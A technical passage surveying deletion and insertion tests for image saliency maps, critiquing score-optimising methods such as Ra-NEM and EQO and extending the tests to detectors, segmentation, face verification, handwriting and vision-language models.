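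If a faithful map is one that shows how the output responds to removal, a method that measures this response directly should beat one that infers it from gradients, so the method's resemblance to the test isn't a flaw. But the resemblance does make the test less independent of the method. If black patches confuse a network, they can distort a RISE map and its deletion score in the same way, and the score won't reveal the error.

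### Training a network to raise the insertion score

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) go further and make the score the training goal. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network that takes the classifier's internal values as input and rates each pixel's importance. They trained this network on 10,000 ImageNet photographs without using the labels. Producing a new map then takes one pass through both networks, which lasts about 0.004 seconds on average, compared with 12.8 seconds for RISE.

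The insertion score is an average over every possible number of visible pixels:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f_c\left(x^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixels, and $x^{(k)}$ is the image with its $k$ highest-ranked pixels kept and the rest replaced. Computing the insertion score exactly would take one run of the classifier per pixel. Ra-NEM instead draws a few values of $k$ at random, runs the classifier on each $x^{(k)}$, and adjusts the second network to raise the class score. The average class score over these random values of $k$ equals the full insertion score in expectation.

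Møller and colleagues also bound the sampling error. If $n$ is the number of values drawn, and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest points on the curve, the chance of missing the true area by more than $t$ is at most

$$2\exp\left(\frac{-2nt^2}{(1-f)(b-a)^2}\right), \qquad f = \frac{n-1}{d}$$

The paper prints $(b-a)$ without the square, which would make the bound depend on the units of the score. For probabilities, the printed version is still true but looser. In the worst case, about 185 values of $k$ guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability. Ra-NEM draws six per image, too few for the bound to give any guarantee at that precision, but the errors tend to cancel over many training steps. On ResNet50, the final score was 0.520 with one value per image, 0.607 with six and 0.617 with eight.

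Selecting the top $k$ pixels poses another difficulty. A tiny change in one pixel's score usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives training no direction. Ra-NEM uses the "Gumbel top-k trick", which treats the map's values $a_i$ as unnormalised log-probabilities:

1. For each pixel, draw a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and compute $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$.
2. Keep the $k$ pixels with the largest $a_i + g_i$. This is equivalent to drawing $k$ pixels without replacement, with probabilities proportional to $e^{a_i}$.
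3. Show the classifier a strict mask that keeps these pixels and replaces all others.
4. When computing the gradient, pretend that the mask was a smooth S-shaped function centred on the $k$-th largest value.

The selection takes a single sort, no matter how large $k$ is. An earlier method repeated a random selection $k$ times, which would be impractical for thousands of pixels.

### When one ranking can't be best at every size

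A map gives only one ranking, but the best set of ten pixels need not contain the best set of nine. Write $T_k^*$ for the set of $k$ pixels that gives the highest class score when only those pixels are visible. Møller and colleagues' monotonicity condition is

$$T_k^* \subset T_{k+1}^* \quad \text{for every } k$$

When each pixel adds a fixed amount to the output, for example, the ranking with the largest insertion area also gives the best set of pixels at every size.

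Suppose instead that the class score is 0.9 when segments B and C are both visible, 0.5 when A is visible without that pair, and 0.1 otherwise. The best single segment is A and the best pair is B and C, so no ranking can put the best segment first and also have the best pair as its top two. The rankings A, B, C, D and B, C, A, D both get an insertion score of 0.60, the highest possible. A reader who looks at only the brightest segment needs the first ranking, and one who looks at the brightest two needs the second.

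Møller and colleagues concede that monotonicity is arguably unrealistic for many real models, but reply that anyone who presents a single graded map implicitly assumes it. This argument defends Ra-NEM against its rivals, but all of them could still mislead a reader about which pixels work together.

### Two meanings of deletion

Møller and colleagues state that the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area if both use the same replacement value. This is true of the deletion curve they define, but not of the deletion score in the RISE paper. Their text describes removing pixels in order of decreasing relevance, while their equation for step $i$ amounts to

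$$c_{\text{del}}(i) = 1 - f_c\left(x^{(d-i)}\right)$$

The $d-i$ highest-ranked pixels stay visible, so the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first. Pihlgren and Främling call this removal order equivalent to insertion. Subtracting each score from one then gives the identity, apart from a negligible difference at the endpoints.

Petsiuk and colleagues remove the highest-ranked pixels first, which produces different images. In the earlier four-segment example, where either A or B is enough for a high score, the ranking A, B, C, D has an insertion score of 0.80. The identity would give a deletion score of 0.20, but the actual score is 0.40. The ranking A, C, B, D has the same insertion score but a deletion score of 0.60, so RISE's deletion score can't be calculated from the insertion score alone.

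The difference affects how to read Ra-NEM's results. During training, the classifier always sees the highest-ranked pixels, so Ra-NEM is never trained on RISE's deletion test. Its reported "faithfulness" is the insertion score with blur minus the deletion score with zeros. Ra-NEM was trained directly for both scores if the evaluation followed the printed equation, but only for the insertion score if the evaluation removed the highest-ranked pixels first. Møller and colleagues cite the RISE paper for their settings but don't state which order they used.

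### Ra-NEM against other methods

The comparison used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that were not in the training set, and higher scores are better. NEMt is an earlier method that also trains a second network, but that network finds a set of important pixels instead of producing a ranking.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
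| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 | 0.390 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |

Ra-NEM has the best average and ranks first on three of the four networks, but fifth of nine on VGG16. Møller and colleagues suggest that this is because Ra-NEM predicts each map without testing it on the image, so it sometimes marks the wrong area. RISE, by contrast, runs the classifier on thousands of masked copies of every image.

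Ra-NEM's lead over RISE on ResNet50 is also uncertain. The paper excludes that comparison from its list of significant differences. Five further training runs of Ra-NEM scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the 0.607 in the main table. Their mean is about 0.591, which leaves a lead of only 0.023. The paper's text also gives the lead over NEMt on ConvNeXt as 0.095, but the table gives 0.028.

Møller and colleagues repeated the ConvNeXt comparison with three replacements:

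| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Ra-NEM wins each time, but it was trained with all three fills. A version trained only with noise provides better evidence. It scored 0.465 on the standard test, which uses blur and zeros, almost the same as the 0.468 of the version trained with all three. The quality of the maps evidently doesn't depend on training with the test's fills, at least on this network. None of these experiments used a generated fill or patches from other photographs.

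A related test sets pixels to zero until the prediction changes, much like the search for a minimal deletion set. On ResNet50, 16.8% of the image had to be zeroed with Ra-NEM and 24.2% with RISE. On ConvNeXt, it was 21.2% and 43.8%. Ra-NEM therefore has an advantage on more than the exact quantity it optimises, though this test also measures only the classifier's output.

### Reaching the same answer by another route

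The network could classify the reduced images correctly for reasons that played no part when it classified the whole photograph. Insertion is particularly vulnerable to this problem because it starts from a fully hidden image. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the area under the insertion curve comes from images far from the training data, while most of the area for deletion comes from more ordinary images. They argue that insertion therefore favours maps that quickly make the image resemble the training data.

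Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, deliberately pushed the insertion score as high as they could. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), makes five masks for each image, which leave about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of it visible. Each mask has a value between 0 (replaced) and 1 (original) at every pixel. With $q$ as the share to replace, $P$ as the number of pixels and $R$ as the replacement image, EQO adjusts the mask $\alpha_q$ to minimise

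$$-z_c\left(\alpha_q \odot x + (1-\alpha_q)\odot R\right) + \beta\left|\sum_i \alpha_q(i) - (1-q)P\right|$$

The first term rewards a high logit $z_c$ for the class, and the second penalises a mask that shows too much or too little. EQO starts with the smallest visible area and makes each larger mask contain the previous one. The map is the average of the five masks.

To see whether the network reached its answer in the same way as on the original photograph, Zhang and McMillan examined its channels, the grids of values that a layer computes. They worked at the last block before the classification layers:

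1. On the original image, switch off the channel whose loss lowers the class probability most, then the next, until the probability has fallen by at least half.
2. Run the insertion test as usual.
3. Run it again with those channels switched off throughout.
4. Divide the second score by the first to get $\rho$.

A $\rho$ of 0.4 means that 40% of the insertion score remains. A value near 1 suggests that the model can classify the reduced images without the channels that supported its original prediction. Zhang and McMillan call this "pathway rerouting".

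They also ran EQO on a completely black image, targeting each of the 999 ImageNet classes that the network hadn't predicted. The image contains no evidence for any of these classes. But the replacement was zero after preprocessing, which is not black, so a mask that blends the image with the replacement can create patterns. The ResNet50 results include two corrected versions of EQO, which the next paragraphs explain.

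| Method | Insertion | Deletion | $\rho$ | Requested class produced from black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 | |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 | |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 | 97.1% |
| EQO, value matching | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 | 0.1% |
| EQO, inactive units only | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 | 0.1% |

Plain EQO has by far the highest insertion score, yet it keeps 82% of that score when the channels are switched off. In a control on VGG16, switching off the same number of random channels hardly changed any method's score, so the number of channels doesn't explain the drops for the other methods. EQO's maps also break into small fragments. In a sample of 100 VGG16 maps, the largest connected piece contained on average 2.4% of the highlighted pixels.

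EQO's poor deletion score is some warning, but subtracting deletion from insertion still gives EQO 0.642, compared with 0.533 for the better corrected version and 0.424 for Grad-CAM. An evaluator who used only that difference, as Møller and colleagues do for their main comparison, would choose EQO's rerouted maps.

The remedy, ClipGrad, has two versions. The "value matching" version compares each activation (a value inside the network) with its value on the original image and cancels any part of an update that would move it further away. The looser version only prevents increases in units that were inactive on the original image. Both versions bring $\rho$ back to the range of ordinary methods and still beat those methods on insertion. The looser version keeps more of EQO's gain.

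Zhang and McMillan also compared the activations directly. Along the insertion sequence, the mean squared difference from the original at ResNet50's last block was 1.494 for EQO, 0.588 for RISE and 0.412 for value matching. They write that EQO also has a lower cosine similarity (agreement in direction, regardless of size) than the other methods, but Integrated Gradients scores 0.485, below EQO's 0.592. EQO therefore differs from the other methods more clearly in the size of its activations than in their direction.

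EQO drives the logit up, while insertion records a softmax probability, which barely changes once that logit is far above the others. A high $\rho$ could therefore mean either that the network used new channels or that it used the remaining original ones much more strongly. The black-image test avoids this ambiguity because the image contained no evidence to begin with.

No single check was enough. A third version of ClipGrad had an ordinary-looking $\rho$ of 0.424 on VGG16 but produced the requested class from black 95.2% of the time. On the transformer DeiT-Small, EQO scored 0.453 on a version of $\rho$ that masks image patches, slightly better than two established methods (0.462 and 0.467), but it produced 99.5% of the requested classes from black. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that every reduced image changes the hidden values somewhat, and that $\rho$ has no threshold beyond which an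 explanation is wrong. They also tested only simple replacements, so more natural ones may limit rerouting.

A high insertion score therefore shows that restoring pixels in the map's order, on a particular background, quickly brings back the class score, but not that the network relied on those pixels in the same way when given the whole image. Ordinary methods all had similar values of $\rho$, which gives little reason to suspect rerouting on this scale. The risk is greater for methods that optimise each map against the output. Ra-NEM falls in between, since it optimises the score during training but doesn't search for a new pattern for each image. Møller and colleagues did not compare the classifier's hidden activations on the masked and original images.

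### Scrambling the weights

The parameter-randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The evaluator replaces the trained weights with random ones, often layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputes the map after each change. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining the trained network.

This can catch faults that deletion and insertion miss. Cooper and colleagues cite evidence that Guided Backpropagation is sometimes unaffected by changes to a network's later layers and essentially reconstructs the image. Yet in their COCO comparison, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.66 on insertion and 0.39 on deletion, slightly better than RISE on both.

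But passing the test shows little by itself. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* leaves the test out of its benchmark because it gives only a pass or a fail and doesn't measure quality. A method that drew a new random map each time would pass. Møller and colleagues score randomisation as the rank correlation between the maps before and after scrambling, with zero as the ideal. Integrated Gradients averages 0.016 and a gradient-based version of SHAP 0.015, but their faithfulness scores are among the lowest in the comparison.

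Partial similarity is also hard to interpret. When only the upper layers are random, the lower ones still detect edges, so a faithful map may keep some of its outlines. Zhang and McMillan saw this in one of their corrected versions. Its maps lost the object's overall structure first and its edges later. Plain EQO would presumably also pass this randomization test, because the patterns it relies on depend closely on the trained weights.

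Ra-NEM's average randomisation score is 0.051, with scores ranging from −0.096 on ConvNeXt to 0.182 on VGG16. Møller and colleagues take the average as evidence that Ra-NEM hasn't simply learned to outline objects. However, Ra-NEM's second network takes only the classifier's internal values as input. Scrambling the classifier scrambles this input, so the map would change even if the second network had learned to outline objects from those values. Møller and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising for a similar reason.

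### Is it legitimate to optimise the score?

If a score measures what an explanation should achieve, it seems reasonable to look for the explanation with the best score. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues, for text models, that every metric implies a search for the explanation that maximises it, and that researchers might as well run that search instead of inventing a method and hoping it scores well. The paper optimises sufficiency and comprehensiveness using beam search, which builds up several promising candidates at once. The resulting explanations matched or outperformed those from LIME and other methods in a wider set of evaluations.

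Møller and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had directly optimised the insertion or deletion curve before. EQO directly optimises the insertion curve. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had already searched for text explanations with the best average score when 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the text stays visible, which are in effect four points on an insertion curve.

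The usual objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains how this can happen to a score that was once valid. Researchers may find that the score tracks quality among existing methods, but new methods designed to score highly no longer resemble the ones on which they checked it. EQO is an example. Among ordinary methods, insertion scores went with similar values of $\rho$, so nothing in the scores indicated that rerouting could be a problem until a method was optimized for the score alone.

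Developers can also optimise the model instead of the map. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to improve sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing a text model's predictions or explanations. The method makes the model's confidence high when only the words marked by the explanation are visible and low when they are missing.

Whether it is reasonable to optimise a map directly for the score depends on what the score is for. Direct optimisation is suitable for finding the smallest part of an image that makes the network output "car", even if the result is scattered fragments. But when the goal is to explain why the network called this photograph a car, the score is only a proxy, and a high optimised score is weak evidence, like high accuracy on training data. The map then needs to pass tests that weren't used to produce it, such as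 removing parts of the image in the opposite order, filling the removed parts with something not used during optimisation, or checking the network's hidden activations.

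## How do the tests change for other tasks and models?

The tests described so far mostly track an image classifier's class score. Other vision models return bounding boxes, a label for every pixel, a decision about whether two photographs show the same person, or text. To compute a deletion or insertion curve for such a model, the evaluator must first choose which number to track and define what counts as removing part of the input.

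| Task | Number tracked | What removal does |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Similarity between the original detection and its closest match | Hides pixels anywhere in the image |
| Semantic segmentation | Mean class probability in a region, or count of correctly labelled pixels | Hides pixels inside the region, outside it, or both |
| Face recognition | Accuracy over a whole test set | Masks pixels in every face |
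| Writer identification | Similarity between a handwriting sample and its altered copy | Turns ink white |
| Image-based question answering | Likelihood of the original response | Hides pixels but keeps the question and response |

### Object detection

A detector marks each object with a box and a class label. Hiding part of the image can shift the box, change the label or make the detection disappear. The detector also produces a new list of candidate boxes for every altered image, without linking any of them to the original detection.

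Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solved this with a similarity score. Their method, D-RISE, describes each candidate by its box $L$, its class probabilities $P$ and its objectness $O$, which is the probability that the box contains any object at all. The similarity between the target detection $t$ and a candidate $j$ is

$$s(t,j) = \text{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

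IoU is the intersection over union of the two boxes, and the middle factor is the cosine similarity of the class probabilities. The last factor is omitted for detectors that don't compute objectness. The score for an altered image is the highest similarity among all its candidates. D-RISE weights its random masks by this score, as RISE does with the class score, and the deletion and insertion curves also plot it.

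Suppose that after some deletion the best candidate for a car has a box overlap of 0.8, a class agreement of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7. The score is the product of these factors, 0.50, although none of them is below 0.7. The curve doesn't show whether the box moved, the label became doubtful or the detector became less sure that anything was there, but plotting the three factors separately would.

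The score can also miss changes in what the detector finds. If two parked cars have boxes that overlap by 0.3, hiding one car completely can still leave a score of almost 0.3, because the other car's box becomes the best match. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the probabilities. If a detector scores each class independently, 0.01 for "car" and zero for everything else has a cosine similarity of 1 with a confident prediction of "car" alone, so only the objectness can reflect the drop in confidence.

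The target can also be an object that the detector missed. Petsiuk and colleagues specified the box and label of a missed backpack, and the map highlighted its straps. A person has to supply the box in such cases, and a deletion test would provide little information because the score starts low.

On the COCO validation photographs, with the detector YOLOv3, the results were:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
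|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.0440 | 0.5622 |
| Simple gradient | 0.0464 | 0.4561 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0762 | 0.4050 |

These figures are mainly of historical interest, since YOLOv3 dates from 2018. D-RISE's lead over the simple gradient on deletion is tiny. The comparison also favours D-RISE, because the two gradient-based methods explained only a class probability, while the test also counted box position and objectness.

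In a separate experiment, Petsiuk and colleagues planted a known cause of detections by training YOLOv3 on photographs with a coloured dot at a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign. When they moved the dot after training, the detector could report a hydrant in empty background, and the D-RISE map for that false detection marked the dot. Moving the dot inside the box made the predicted box narrower, so the dot had influenced location as well as class. The paper shows examples but reports no scores, though the set-up could test whether a metric rates the map that marks the dot more highly.

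### Semantic segmentation

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, reduce its output to one number by averaging the probability of class $c$ over a region $M$:

$$s_c(x,M) = \frac{\sum_u M_u\, p_c(x)_u}{\sum_u M_u}$$

Here $M_u$ is 1 for pixels in the region and 0 elsewhere. The evaluator takes the 20% of the region's pixels that the map ranks highest, replaces them with a mean value, and records the relative drop in $s_c$. A large drop counts in the map's favor. The evaluator then repeats the test on the top 20% of pixels outside the region, where a large change counts against the map.

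The study used two photo datasets, Pascal VOC and SBD, and three pretrained networks. It compared two gradient-based methods (GPA and EGA), an occlusion method called RIA that hides the cells of a 14×14 grid, and the paper's own method, DEA, which combines RIA with EGA. Hiding RIA's top pixels inside the region lowered confidence there by 45% on SBD and 52% on VOC, compared with 22% and 29% for EGA. DEA beat EGA in all 17 runs. Both results are expected because RIA builds its map from drops in the same $s_c$ that the test measures, and DEA contains RIA's map.

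The order reversed when Sakib and colleagues restored the top pixels to a blank image. On SBD, the gains were 0.281 for GPA, 0.226 for EGA, 0.114 for DEA and 0.097 for RIA. They say insertion favours broad maps and treat it only as a complementary check. But their test restores the same number of pixels for every map, so breadth alone can't explain the reversal.

The test outside the region is harder to defend. Like a box test, it penalises a faithful map when the network recognises a car partly by the road. It also uses only the ranking, so it hides 20% of the background even when the map gives the background almost no importance. If the object fills a tenth of the image, that is nine times as many pixels as the test hides inside the object.

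For EGA on VOC, hiding outside pixels produced an average change of 2.565 with the network DeepLabV3, compared with about 0.265 and 0.116 for the other two networks. Confidence can't fall by more than 100%, so an average change of over 250% must come largely from images where hiding the background made the network *more* confident. Sakib and colleagues attribute the outlier to the network, but their choice of region may also contribute. They set out to explain predicted regions, but their experiments use regions from human labels, which can contain an object that the network largely missed. The original confidence is then close to zero, so a small rise produces a huge ratio. Using the network's own predicted region would make such ratios less likely and remove the need for annotation.

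Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour, in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI in Semantic Segmentation*, count pixels instead of averaging probabilities. They hide either the part of the heat map above a threshold of 0.4 or everything else, then run the network again. They tested six activation-based methods on aerial images of buildings. The table gives the share of building pixels the network still found and, in the last column, the share of background it wrongly labelled as building.

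| Method | Buildings found, marked part hidden | Buildings found, only marked part visible | Background labelled as building, only marked part visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 93.6% | 93.6% | 1.4% |
| Score-CAM | 49.1% | 74.8% | 45.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 75.1% | 49.0% | 59.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 85.7% | 54.8% | 72.9% |
| Eigen-CAM | 89.0% | 47.5% | 40.3% |

Score-CAM finds the most influential pixels by both building measures, and Hammoud and colleagues call it the most reliable method. They describe its regions as broad but don't report how much of the image each method marked, so Score-CAM could have come first on both measures only because it marked a larger area.

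The last column suggests that altering the images badly impaired the network's labelling. With most of the picture hidden, the network labelled between 40% and 73% of the background as building. The paper's text gives Score-CAM's precision (the share of pixels labelled as building that are building) in this test as 0.94, but its table gives 0.29.

A third version of the test keeps the marked pixels and all the true building pixels visible. With Grad-CAM's map, the network still found only 57.7% of the building pixels. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that the surroundings are essential to the network. They may be right, but a network that handles blank surroundings poorly would give the same result. Replacing the true building mask with the network's own prediction barely changed the figures (55.8% for Grad-CAM), which suggests that the test doesn't need human labels to build its images. It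 still uses them to count correct pixels, but the network's original output could replace them there too.

### Comparing faces and handwriting

A face-verification network turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers, and reports a match if the similarity between two embeddings exceeds a threshold. In *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) mask the top-ranked pixels of every face in a test set, verify all the pairs again, and compute the area under the network's accuracy curve as the masks grow. For face identification, where the network searches a gallery for the person in a new photograph, they instead track the share of searches that place the right person among the top $N$ results.

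These scores describe a method's performance on a whole dataset, so a single map has no deletion score of its own. Accuracy also changes only when similarity crosses the threshold. If the threshold is 0.4, a fall in similarity from 0.9 to 0.5 leaves the curve flat.

A saliency map for a pair of faces should show what they share if they match and where they differ if they don't. Lu and colleagues test the two kinds of map separately. Their method, CorrRISE, covers random patches of a face and correlates each pixel's visibility with the similarity score. Pixels with a positive correlation count as similar, and those with a negative correlation count as dissimilar. The table shows percentages for the LFW face collection. xFace is another occlusion method, and FGGB uses gradients.

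| Method | Deletion, matching | Insertion, matching | Deletion, non-matching | Insertion, non-matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrRISE | 23.37 | 87.15 | 79.64 | 90.23 |
| CorrRISE with mixed faces | 23.46 | 87.17 | 63.65 | 93.60 |
| xFace | 25.54 | 87.13 | 75.59 | 92.70 |
| FGGB | 25.67 | 84.43 | 44.99 | 93.06 |

The occlusion methods do slightly better than FGGB on matching pairs and far worse on deletion for non-matching ones. Lu and colleagues explain that two different faces already have low similarity, so covering part of one hardly changes it. To address this, they add a mixed image, made by placing a few patches from the first face on the second. If those patches contain the features that distinguish the two people, the mixed image will look less like the second face. This improved the deletion score considerably, though FGGB stayed well ahead.

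The deletion test has a similar weakness for non-matching pairs. The network is right about such a pair as long as the similarity stays low, so accuracy can fall only if the alteration makes two different people look alike. Lu and colleagues warn that a network may match two unrelated faces merely because both are masked, so they mask one face at a time when they make a map. But their evaluation masks the entire test set, apparently including both faces in a pair, so the masks themselves may cause some of the fall in accuracy.

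In face identification, the user sees the explanation as a set of maps on the gallery faces. The test alters the new photograph instead, using an average of its maps for the closest matches, because altering the gallery would take too long. CorrRISE scored best, with 14.30 for deletion and 64.81 for insertion when only the top result counted, but these scores are weak evidence of how good the gallery maps are.

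Removal is unusually natural for handwriting, because whitened ink looks like blank paper. In *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification*, Pundy, Peer and Kleber (2025) whiten only ink pixels and track the similarity between a snippet of a page and its altered copy. This tests which ink determines the snippet's embedding, which isn't necessarily the ink that makes two different pages match.

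They also score maps differently from most studies. For each snippet, they check whether the map scores better than a random order, and they report the percentage of snippets where it does, regardless of the margin. A higher percentage is therefore better for both deletion and insertion, and a map no better than chance would get about 50%.

| Network (CVL dataset, writer identification) | Pixel-level map, deletion | Pixel-level map, insertion | Similarity map, deletion | Similarity map, insertion |
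|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 89.7% | 95.3% | 25.6% | 97.7% |
| ResNet20 | 12.9% | 95.0% | 8.6% | 100.0% |
| ResNet50 | 55.6% | 98.3% | 8.3% | 98.8% |

The pixel-level maps come from gradients, and the similarity maps come from the network's last convolutional layer. Across all three datasets and both tasks, the similarity maps won 89.8% to 100% of the insertion comparisons but 7.2% to 34.5% of the deletion ones. A map unrelated to the network shouldn't do worse than chance so consistently on deletion.

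The shape of the removed area probably explains this. Random deletion removes a little ink from every letter, whereas a smooth map erases one compact patch and leaves the other words intact. Pundy and colleagues suggest that the network can then identify the writer from the untouched text. Smoothness also helps on insertion, because a few complete letters reveal more about a writer than scattered dots do. Random patches of a similar size would be a fairer baseline for these maps.

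### Answers in words

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, keep the original response fixed and measure how likely the model finds it after a change to the image. With $x'$ as the altered image, $q$ as the question and $t_1,\dots,t_T$ as the tokens of the response, the average log-likelihood is

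$$\ell(x') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\log p\left(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1},\, q,\, x'\right)$$

They rescale it so that the original image $x$ gets 100 and a blank image gets 0:

$$100\cdot\frac{\ell(x')-\ell(\text{blank})}{\ell(x)-\ell(\text{blank})}$$

They report this value after changing 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels, without computing an area under the curve. The tests used the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 1,000 images from each of the datasets COCO Caption, OpenPSG and GranDf. The results for COCO Caption include two methods designed for transformers, ATTN-LRP and TAM.

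| Method | Deletion, 5% / 15% / 30% | Insertion, 5% / 15% / 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency-R1's map | 70.96 / 59.45 / 50.34 | 0.06 / 14.39 / 45.22 |
| ATTN-LRP | 76.42 / 64.22 / 52.92 | −0.06 / 12.10 / 45.67 |
| TAM | 83.91 / 79.33 / 73.29 | 0.02 / 23.54 / 45.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.19 / 82.44 / 78.34 | −0.10 / 2.47 / 28.02 |

Saliency-R1's map adds up each image patch's direct contributions to the scores of the response's tokens, which requires no extra runs of the model. It had the best deletion value in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and pixel share, but the best insertion value in only three. TAM was a distant third on deletion here but clearly ahead on insertion at the 15% pixel share. The comparison did not include a random ranking.

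Some insertion values are well below zero. On GranDf, showing the model the 5% of pixels that ATTN-LRP ranked highest gave −13.54, so the response was less likely than with no image. The fragments may have resembled something else or been too unlike a normal image.

Gong and colleagues also use their maps for training. They reward the model when the map for its response falls inside a human-drawn box, and they treat this overlap as a sign of faithful reasoning. With the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of the map inside the box rose from 19.26% to 30.08%, which makes the maps more plausible. But the deletion and insertion tests used a model without this training, so they can't show whether the maps stayed faithful once the model was rewarded for them. A separate test gives some evidence that the training changed the model itself. Adding noise to the foreground lowered the trained model's accuracy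 by 16.4 points and the original model's by 10.0.

A long response makes a single score harder to interpret because the average hides which words changed. Suppose the response is "A brown dog is lying on the grass", with each of its eight words counted as one token. If hiding the dog cuts the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.01 and leaves the other words alone, the average log-likelihood falls by 0.56. Multiplying the probability of every word by 0.57 gives the same fall, so the score alone doesn't show whether hiding the dog affected one word or the whole sentence.

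Many words in a response hardly depend on the picture. A model can predict "the" after "lying on" without the picture, and it can predict a later mention of the dog from an earlier one. Gong and colleagues observe that some words, such as prepositions, receive little contribution from earlier steps, and they give these words less weight in the map. Their test still weights every token equally, so the score doesn't use the same weighting as the map.

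Because the wording is fixed, the score also falls when the altered image makes "puppy" more probable than "dog", even though the description has barely changed. And one map has to cover the whole sentence. "Dog" and "grass" depend on different parts of the picture, and the first 5% of pixels may cover only one of them. To find out why the model wrote "dog", an evaluator could make a map for that word alone and track only its probability, which brings the test close to the one for a classifier.
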